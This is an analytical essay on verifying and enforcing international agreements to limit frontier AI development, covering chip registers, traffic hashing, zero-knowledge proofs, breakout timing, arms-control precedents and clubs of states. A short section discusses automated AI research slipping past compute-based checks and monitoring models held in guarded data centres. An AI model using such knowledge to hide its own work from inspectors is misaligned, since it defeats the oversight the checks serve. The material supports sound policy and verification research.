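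Banks and others have long used sealed cases for security chips, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that engineers would have to adapt the cases for AI chips, which produce a lot of heat. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In the summer of 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no AI verification technology was mature.

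A simpler option is to slow the connections between chips, which MIRI's draft treaty allows. A group of 128 chips might keep fast links to one another but have only a slow link to the outside, just fast enough to send text to customers. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

### Asking the staff

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the optimistic case for relying on such simple methods. Inspectors would work beside a company's employees, question them and examine the hardware. The article compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing.

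That seems right for a company whose offices inspectors can enter. It is less convincing for a secret government project with a small, carefully chosen team. A Chinese engineer who reported such a project to foreigners would be taking a terrible risk, and an American with a security clearance could go to prison for doing the same. Intelligence agencies might still find the project, but they would often struggle to prove to other countries that it exists without exposing their sources.

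### What it would cost to get ready

Fist and colleagues found that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions, which is a lot for a university but very little for a government or a large AI company. Officials could introduce some checks on exported chips within about a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

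Fist and colleagues also propose a contest in which teams with real clusters sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching other teams that cheat. This would be a much better test than most experiments so far, in which the same researchers designed both the detector and the disguises.

Cheaper monitoring would make an agreement easier to start and to keep. In Gan's example, a pause stays worthwhile for about 19 months, but if monitoring cost twice as much, the pause would not be worthwhile even on the first day.

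### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that nobody is cheating, without learning secrets that would help their own country catch up. Military planners could also use a complete list of data centres to choose targets. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses and, as he acknowledges, leaves out the risk of exposing secrets. Some scholars believe this risk is a major reason arms control agreements are rare.

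One way to check compliance is to let inspectors collect hashes of a data centre's traffic instead of the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would hash everything that goes in or out and send only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter would give the data centre's owner a copy of the signal sent to the inspectors, so the owner could confirm that it contained nothing else.

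Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them. The owner would send the data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and report only whether it was permitted. If the owner had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre but would not stop the work itself, so they expect to add taps between the chips. The secure facility is a bigger problem, because both governments would have to believe that its computers neither leaked secrets nor gave false answers. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

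Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid some of this. These mathematical procedures convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a company fixes its choice of model in advance and then proves how well the model does on particular texts, without showing its weights. For most of the calculations involved, creating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could check the proof in less than half a second.

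That is fast, though frontier models are much larger. But the proof covers only the model the company chooses to present. It does not show how much compute was used to train that model, or whether the company has a better one. Inspectors would still need a record of what the chips had done.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this problem for decades. They can confirm that a warhead is genuine, without learning its design, by comparing its radiation with that of a reference warhead. But they must first know that the reference is genuine. Kimpson notes that his recordings of permitted work raise the same difficulty.

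### Scattered training

Most of these checks assume that a large training run needs many chips in one place. Newer methods let groups of chips exchange results less often, which can cut the traffic between them by a factor of about 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Ordinary internet connections might then be fast enough to link them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents.

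Nobody knows whether training spread across many sites can keep up with the frontier. If it can, a 10^24 FLOP run might use ten sites with 100 chips each, and none would stand out from the air. Slow links between groups of chips would also hinder training less, and the rhythm in power use that a building's meter can detect might disappear. A chip register would be less affected because it tracks each chip wherever it goes. This is a good reason to start with a register, even though satellites are easier to use.

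### Better algorithms

Estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of two to six each year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median factor of about ten per year, but individual estimates ranged from two to 400, and the paper calls its method quite unreliable.

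The differences matter a great deal. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the same model takes 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

By then, inspectors would be looking for projects that need 1,000 chips instead of 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first kind of check to fail. Inspectors could still watch the chips they knew about and follow new ones from the factory, though at a higher cost. Governments that wanted an agreement would therefore have a strong reason to find existing chips early, while a dangerous project still needs many of them.

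The past rate of efficiency gains may overstate the danger from small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes accounted for 88% of the gains it studied, and that both helped large runs far more than small ones. Someone cheating with 1,000 chips might therefore benefit much less from new methods than a company with 100,000. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, the gains might also slow. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might start looking for methods that work well in small runs, and a cap would give them a reason to do so.

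This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as compute, but research is even harder to check because it may need very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants, whistleblower protection and reviews of training code. He acknowledges that some are not ready and some may prove undesirable.

### When AI does the research

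Many proposed checks try to distinguish training a model from running one. Automated research makes that distinction less useful, because a company could run thousands of copies of a permitted model to read papers, write code and plan experiments for its successor. Power meter readings would be much like those from a busy chatbot service. Kimpson's detector probably wouldn't flag this activity either, since the chips would be doing the kind of work the company had declared.

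Inspectors would have to find out what the models were working on. They could sample the models' work through a system like Cankaya's and have it checked for forbidden research in a secure facility. There would be far too much text for people to read, so an AI would have to read most of it, and both governments would need to trust that AI.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a guarded data centre and monitoring everything the model does there. They also suggest training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for models like those of 2024 after a few years of work, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

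AI systems that do research would still have to test their ideas. Their larger experiments would be detectable as training runs, but the smaller ones might fall below any compute cap. A company that needed fewer human researchers would also have fewer people who could report violations. Evaluators working inside the company could detect automated research much more easily than a compute meter could, though American evaluators would not reassure Beijing.

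## Would an agreement be obeyed?

Catching a violation helps only if the other side still has time to act on it. Suppose one country secretly resumes training during a pause. Its rival needs some time to detect the breach (D) and more time to respond (R). Together these must be shorter than the breakout (B), the time the cheat needs to gain a decisive advantage:

D + R < B

A government might keep an agreement that failed this test, but its rival would be relying on its goodwill.

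### How the time runs out

Gan counts a breakout as complete when a cheating follower catches up with the halted leader. Catching up takes less time as both countries add chips. Suppose inspectors need four months to find the secret project, the leader's government needs two months to confirm the evidence and decide what to do, and the leader's companies need three months to restart their work. The response then comes nine months after the cheating began.

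| Pause so far | Time the follower needs to catch up | Result of a nine-month response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3 months to spare |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | Just too late |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | More than 3 months too late |

Inspectors who could find the project in time on the first day would be too slow a year later. By month 24, they would have about three weeks to find it.

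Recursive self-improvement could shorten the breakout much more. Gan's model covers progress from AI that automates the engineering part of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half takes about 15 months and the second only three, because each model speeds up work on the next. If both countries paused halfway and the leader cheated, it could finish about six months before a response that took nine months. The 18-month total comes from a scenario, not measurements, but the reasoning favours pausing early.

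*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, warns that once AI can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited compute. Governments might then have to delete their strongest models and go back to weaker ones. Checking that nobody had kept a copy would be very difficult.

However, a leader that is overtaken might still finish first. In Gan's example, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits three years to restart. The follower overtakes the leader but still reaches the final milestone second, because once it is ahead it has nobody left to copy. The test therefore matters most if a temporary lead is itself dangerous, for instance because it lets a country disable its rival's computers.

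A treaty can also deter cheating without catching every cheat. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. In the same model, cheating would still succeed 51% of the time under the most monitoring that both countries would pay for. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably want a better chance of catching a rival in time.

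### Ways to respond to a breach

The simplest response to a violation is to resume development too. A government can do this without asking anyone, so the threat is fairly believable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if chips reported violations almost immediately, the other side could match a breach before the violator gained much. The violator would then have only hours to do something decisive.

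But matching a breach restarts the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, and a frightened government might prefer not to. In Gan's example, a race between the two countries carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, and a country that catches the other cheating still does better by racing than by waiting. If that chance were above about 53%, with his other numbers unchanged, the country would do better to stay paused. The threat to match a breach is therefore weakest when leaders are most afraid of AI, which is also when they are most likely to sign a ban, so people who want a ban need some other penalty.

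The threat to cut off chip supplies is credible against most countries, including China, because the United States already restricts sales. But a cutoff wouldn't affect chips the violator has already installed, and a breakout lasting a few months would rely mainly on those. It would work better against a country that cheated slowly over several years. If the United States were the violator, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from a country they depend on for military protection, which is hard to imagine.

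Broader trade sanctions also take time to work. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted detailed limits only in 2015. Sanctions on the United States or China would also hurt the countries that imposed them, so a violator might reasonably expect them to be mild or brief.

Sabotage could be a faster response, and a treaty would at least give governments inspectors' evidence before they tried it. But it is dangerous because the target might not see it as a limited penalty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether there is a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one possibility, found in several proposals, in which each member holds a key to the others' AI chips and can halt them by withholding it. Members could then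 respond almost immediately without crossing a border. But the hardware is not ready, and a country might withhold its key in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs.

Finke assumes that members will have no such keys, and he thinks great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. A reputation for keeping promises is less valuable to a government that expects superintelligence to free it from needing partners than to one that expects to go on trading and negotiating.

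MIRI's draft treaty makes military force the last resort. A small country with one large data centre might well believe the threat. The United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so the threat is less believable between them and far more dangerous. Even against a much weaker country, bombing can have a serious drawback, as recent events in Iran illustrate.

### The nuclear treaty and three countries that tested it

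*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that Washington and Beijing limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. It argues that the verification system for nuclear weapons "has held for over fifty years". This is partly right, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it; and North Korea, the only country to have left it. But Iraq, North Korea and Iran each exposed a different weakness in the system.

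Iraq let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material while it secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the same complex that inspectors visited. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and they then dismantled it. In 2003 the United States invaded, claiming that Iraq was again hiding banned weapons, but found no active programme. After inspections have missed real cheating, governments can be too ready to believe later accusations that are false.

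Inspectors caught North Korea quickly, but the response failed. In 1992 they found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. The next year North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal just before the notice expired. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor. That deal collapsed, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not stop it, and an attack would have greatly endangered Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery.

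The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium to lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to these limits. The United States left the deal anyway in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report on Naharnet, the attacks left much of the programme in ruins, and Iran has not let inspectors into the affected sites since. The IAEA is supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it has been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment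 plant at Isfahan on the day the attacks began, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

Iran now refuses to discuss new inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. In November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for a review of the country's membership of the treaty, as Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for Xinhua. Tserkovny (2026) wrote in the Russian magazine *Profil* that members of parliament have registered bills to withdraw. Using force gained time, but inspectors lost much of their knowledge of what remained. Strikes on a country's data centres might similarly destroy most of its chips and end any chance of finding the rest.

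### Treaties on germs, missiles and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and much of the truth stayed hidden until a scientist who defected in 1989 revealed it, almost two decades after the convention was signed. Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, admitted the violation in 1992.

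Missiles were easier to control by treaty. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each country stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles, and it left the treaty in 2019. The treaty had removed a class of weapons for about two decades, but it collapsed once one member cheated and an outsider grew stronger.

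Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restrict trade with non-members, and pay for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Members have phased out 98% of these chemicals, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Finding the problem took about six years, which was soon enough because the ozone layer changes slowly, but would be far too slow for AI.

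#### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. A third limit of 800 covered both deployed launchers and those in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that this limit was meant to prevent a breakout, in which a country quickly deploys hundreds of spare launchers. Inspections stopped during the COVID pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that both countries nevertheless stayed within the treaty's numerical limits.

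This suggests that rivals may keep to a limit for a while without inspections if they have little to gain by exceeding it. Critics saw a dangerous precedent, and one told RFE/RL that the United States should not have observed the limits without demanding that inspections resume.

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, and Trump had said the idea sounded good but apparently never formally answered. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) notes that this left the US and Russian nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades, with no active talks to replace them.

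Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. In November he, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has less reason to accept a cap because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, as the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return. In talks on an AI treaty, Beijing might well ask a similar question about chips.

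### Do treaties work in general?

Individual cases can support almost any view of treaties, so a team led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada tried to measure their effects across many fields. The team published its review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says it searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

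The studies measured very different things, such as pollution and child labour, so the team converted each result into a standard score that measures the effect's size relative to its statistical uncertainty. It then combined the scores for each field and looked for treaty features associated with better results.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, with or without a way to punish violators. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no significant benefit on average. In these five fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature associated with better results, unlike complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

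This favours Trager and colleagues' automatic trade bans over declarations such as the Manchester Compact. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to work better, which favours starting with Washington and Beijing. But there are good reasons not to apply the review too directly to arms control:

- It covers only treaties with more than two members, so it leaves out the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. A treaty between the United States and China would fall outside it too.
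- A lack of measurable effect is not proof that a treaty failed. Nobody can observe how many countries would have nuclear weapons today without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Governments choose which treaties to join, and may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that treaties can select willing countries and still change their behaviour, but separating the two effects is hard.
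- Inspectors in arms control give the other side time to respond, which oversight of a human rights treaty rarely does. The result on transparency therefore says little about inspecting data centres.

The review counts something as an enforcement mechanism only if a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a consequence. No such body could easily punish the United States or China, so penalties would have to come from the other country or from allies willing to join in.

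### What AI shares with the successes and the failures

A limit on very large training runs has some of the advantages that helped the missile treaties. Inspectors can count chips, as they counted launchers, and two governments could agree on most of the terms. It also resembles the Montreal Protocol, because a few companies control the supply of chips and members could restrict trade with countries that don't join.

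China and the United States could accept a pause for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that some supporters of the 1972 treaty on missile defences wanted disarmament, while others wanted stability or an advantage over the other side. China might accept a pause to stop the United States from throttling its AI development, and the United States might accept one to gain time for safety research.

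A ban on AI research looks much more like the Biological Weapons Convention. A small team can do forbidden work in an ordinary building, with equipment that has many peaceful uses, and the strongest evidence may come from a defector. MIRI needs such a ban to make its compute cap last, so its treaty would depend on the kind of promise that, judging by past treaties, seems hardest to check.

Small violations would also matter more than they did under New START. A country that hid 50 extra warheads would have gained little against a rival with 1,550. One hidden training run might change the balance of power if it produced a system that could improve itself. Frontier AI also lacks the ready substitutes that helped the Montreal Protocol.

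### Withdrawal and new leaders

A country that leaves openly is less dangerous than one that cheats, because its rival doesn't have to detect anything. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. In the example above, a government needed two months to decide and its companies needed three to restart. With four months' notice, the companies would restart only a month after the departing country was free to resume.

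However, Finke chose four months for an outsider that still had to build a data centre after getting the chips. A departing member might already have everything it needed, and could spend the four months preparing data and plans. MIRI's requirement to disable large clusters before leaving would prevent this only if the departing government obeyed it.

Finke would have the agreement run for five years, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the members then disagreed, they could extend it by two years or end it. None of the comparable treaties he examined specifies conditions for ending once it has succeeded. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. International law generally forbids members to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, but that would not physically stop a government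 from restarting its data centres.

Even a short agreement could outlast the leaders who signed it, so China has good reason to ask whether the United States would keep its promise for the full term. The United States joined the Paris Agreement on climate change under one president, left under the next, rejoined under a third and then left again. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a hypothetical pause from 2035 to 2040, which would have to survive the presidential election of 2036.

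New governments sometimes keep their predecessors' promises. The Soviet Union signed the first START treaty in July 1991 and ceased to exist five months later. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its obligations, and the treaty ran its full 15 years. Congress could make an AI agreement more durable by writing its limits into American law, which a later president could not repeal alone. A Chinese law would reassure Washington less, because the Communist Party could change it without winning over an opposition.

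## Could smaller groups of states begin without both powers?

A treaty between the United States and China might take years to negotiate, so some people would rather start with whichever countries are willing and bring in the others later. They disagree about whether the first members should be the world's democracies, the United States and the allies that help make its chips, or "middle powers" such as Canada, Germany and Japan, which have large economies but no company that can match the leading American or Chinese developers.

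### How a club grows

A treaty that prevented an AI catastrophe would benefit every country, including those that refused to join, so each has a reason to leave the burden to others. Some economists would solve this with a club, whose members share a benefit they can deny to outsiders. In a 2015 study of climate policy, William Nordhaus found that a voluntary agreement to cut emissions deeply would not last, but that small trade penalties on outsiders could keep a large group of countries in the agreement.

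A club of states could share AI chips, models or access to its members' markets. Suppose its safety rules cost each member 6 a year, and dealing with each of the other members is worth 0.5 a year. A country then gains from joining only if the club has more than 12 other members. A smaller club tends to shrink because its members are losing money, while a larger one tends to grow because each new member makes it more attractive to the next country. The founders can reach that size by subsidising early members, or by agreeing that the rules take effect only when enough countries have signed.

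By the same arithmetic, a leading AI power might never join. If it would lose 100 from a cap on its largest training runs, it would stay out even if all 192 other UN members had joined, because it would gain only 96 from dealing with them.

The Montreal Protocol worked partly as a club, since its members restricted trade with outsiders. But it could take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. If an AI treaty instead required ratification by countries with two-thirds of the world's compute, it could start without China but not without the United States, which has most of the supply.

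### A coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies form a coalition to build AI according to their common values. Members would require outside testing of powerful models and could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. They would share chips and chip-making machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also cooperate on defence, medicine and the economic effects of AI. Less natural allies could join later if they met the coalition's standards.

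Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join. Failing that, he wanted democracies to be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. He did not explain how democracies might bargain with Beijing, and did not add a step for coordinating with authoritarian governments until September. Requiring members to reject AI-powered repression would make that bargain harder, because China would probably have to change how it governs before it could join. Reducing the risk of losing control of AI would require much less from Beijing, such as a training limit that inspectors could check.

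In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a Toda Peace Institute article, Ryan (2026) objects that the dangers would cross the coalition's borders. Inspectors who could enter only friendly countries would miss dangerous projects elsewhere, and outsiders would have little reason to respect rules they had not helped to write. This objection is strong in China's case, because China is the outsider closest to the frontier. Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification, and that a body with wider membership than any one coalition have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

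Bringing rivals into the talks does not guarantee inspections either. Ryan acknowledges that the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, after a decade of negotiations. Working through the UN would also require support from the United States, which opposes global governance of AI. A smaller coalition could at least start work on common tests while the wider talks dragged on.

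### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a club open to most countries willing to follow its rules. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop outsiders from undercutting them. An international body would set the standards, and its experts and other members would check how well each country applied them. This resembles the certification of states that Trager and colleagues proposed. A country that broke the rules could be shut out of the club and lose its supply of frontier chips and software.

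The threat is believable because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. In return for following the rules, poorer members might get cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash.

O'Keefe warns that a country could collect chips and model weights, then leave the club and keep them. The club could instead give members access to models run in data centres elsewhere, but whoever controlled those data centres could cut them off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the order. The following week, at the G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron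 urged the wealthy democracies to cooperate on AI regulation, according to Newsday (2026). A government that accepted foreign safety rules in exchange for American AI would want some protection against another such order.

American chip policy has also shifted. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on chip sales to close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This is the closest the United States has come to the tiered access that a chip club would need, though the rule's main aims were security and keeping chips from China. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, days before most of it was due to apply.

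O'Keefe accepts that if China built an independent chip industry, the club would be "seriously weakened" unless it let China in. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, so exclusion from the club would hurt most countries today. It would hurt them less than in 2024, though, because they can now download strong Chinese models without accepting any safety rules.

### When a club becomes a rival bloc

Pax Silica, the American-led group for chips and minerals, already works somewhat like a club. It has grown quickly, but it was not set up to restrain AI. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official who promotes the group, wants people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology".

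In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had endorsed a related American statement on AI, but could not establish whether officials had sent it or would. According to Brookings, the draft told the countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The most likely target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, since Kazakhstan had joined both it and Pax Silica. But the letter did not name China, and its wording could also cover a project run by, say, Japan and Germany.

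Such a demand would change a country's calculation about whether to join. In the example above, suppose the Chinese organisation offers a country benefits worth 3 and asks for nothing in return. If the country can join both, it should join the American club once that has more than 12 other members. If it has to choose, it should pick the American club only if that has more than 18. Some countries would choose the Chinese side, making it more attractive to the next country. Two rival blocs could then grow side by side.

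A club is most likely to lead to rival blocs if it judges countries by their alliances instead of their conduct, and if the outsiders have enough chips and money to form their own group. O'Keefe says that Chips for Peace might at first look like COCOM, the committee through which Western governments kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM was not meant to include the Soviet Union, and the superpowers negotiated their arms control treaties separately. A safety club would need to let China qualify by doing something such as accepting inspections, without first becoming an American ally.

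### What leverage middle powers have

Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise in one part of the AI supply chain until others cannot do without them. The obvious model is the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests how much influence ASML gives the Netherlands. Its author, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about their talks from 2022 to 2024.

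The Americans wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling some of its older but still advanced machines to China. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and imposed controls that June, but let some shipments continue until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. These sales are weak evidence of Dutch influence, because the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance and the Dutch revoked licences soon after the Americans complained.

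None of the former American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had made them hesitate. Washington could claim authority over ASML's exports because the machines depend on American technology, a power one official called a "pistol on the table". A Dutch embargo could have hurt the United States, but it could also have ruined ASML, because the light source for its best machines comes from San Diego.

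Dylan concludes that a middle power must have something the leading power cannot replace, must lose less than the leading power by withholding it, and must be able to withstand retaliation. These conditions are demanding, but the Dutch talks were a limited test of them because the Netherlands was facing pressure over sales to China and was not trying to restrain American AI. Its government might accept much greater losses if it believed an American company was about to cause a catastrophe.

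Several countries could also act together, but guywj observes in *The Future's Not Set* that no coalition of middle powers has yet pooled its leverage over AI. The Dutch company ASML needs German mirrors and lasers for its chipmaking machines, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory, and Taiwan makes the chips. Together these countries could stop most production of new AI chips, but existing data centres would keep running, and most of the countries rely on American protection.

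Minerals give middle powers less bargaining power. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) includes silicon and rare earths in the supply chain that gives countries leverage, but China dominates rare-earth refining and would benefit most from threatening to restrict supplies.

Brookings advises middle powers to use their governments' buying power rather than threaten Washington. Public bodies in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. If Europe, Japan and South Korea promised part of their public spending to each other's suppliers, their companies could invest in AI for hospitals, railways and power grids without waiting for a market to develop. This would make them less dependent on American and Chinese AI, but it would not slow AI development in the United States or China.

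Other plans might speed up the race. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Yoshua Bengio and others, calls on mid-sized economies to cooperate on frontier models, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). That could give them more say but also add another competitor. Forethought suggests that middle powers should help the United States beat China and ask for guarantees in return. Their leverage would last only as long as the race, so a government that relied on it would have a reason to oppose a slowdown.

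Some opponents of superintelligence want middle powers to be much more confrontational. They propose a treaty that would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its people. Members would restrict trade in AI with outsiders, then escalate to sanctions and a full embargo if the United States or China crossed agreed red lines. The European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada would easily meet the GDP threshold, but they have only about 8% of the world's people, so they would probably need India. An embargo would be ruinous for many members, and a superpower that expected to have superintelligence within a year might wait it out.

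### What a partial group could achieve

Diplomacy has moved faster than any of these plans. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published in September, a group of leaders asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. By the next day, the signatories had grown to 21 countries and the European Commission, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Britain is pursuing its own Manchester Compact.

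France and five other countries signed a more detailed declaration in Paris on 9 November. They promised to develop common ways of evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies among the first signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the declaration had no means of enforcement. That criticism is fair, but OpenAI and Anthropic can share test results even if the United States has not signed a treaty.

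A group with a large market can make some of these promises compulsory. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents, wherever the companies are based. If Japan, South Korea and Canada adopted the same rules, companies would find it more expensive to avoid them. But a company could still delay releasing a model in those countries, or keep its best model private and use it for AI research. Rules about what companies sell are therefore much less effective at limiting recursive self-improvement.

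| Goal | Middle powers alone | United States and allies, without China |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Yes, if companies cooperate | Yes |
| Incident reports | From companies that want to sell to them | From most leading developers |
| Denying chips to outsiders | Only with American consent | Mostly, while China's own chips lag |
| A cap on the leading developers | No | Only on American and allied companies |

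MIRI argues that even a ban on superintelligence could work without every country joining, but it expects both the United States and China to join early. A small country that stayed out could attract researchers from member states or host secret projects, but it would struggle to get enough chips. China could get enough chips, so a cap that applied only to the United States and its allies would probably last only until Chinese developers caught up.

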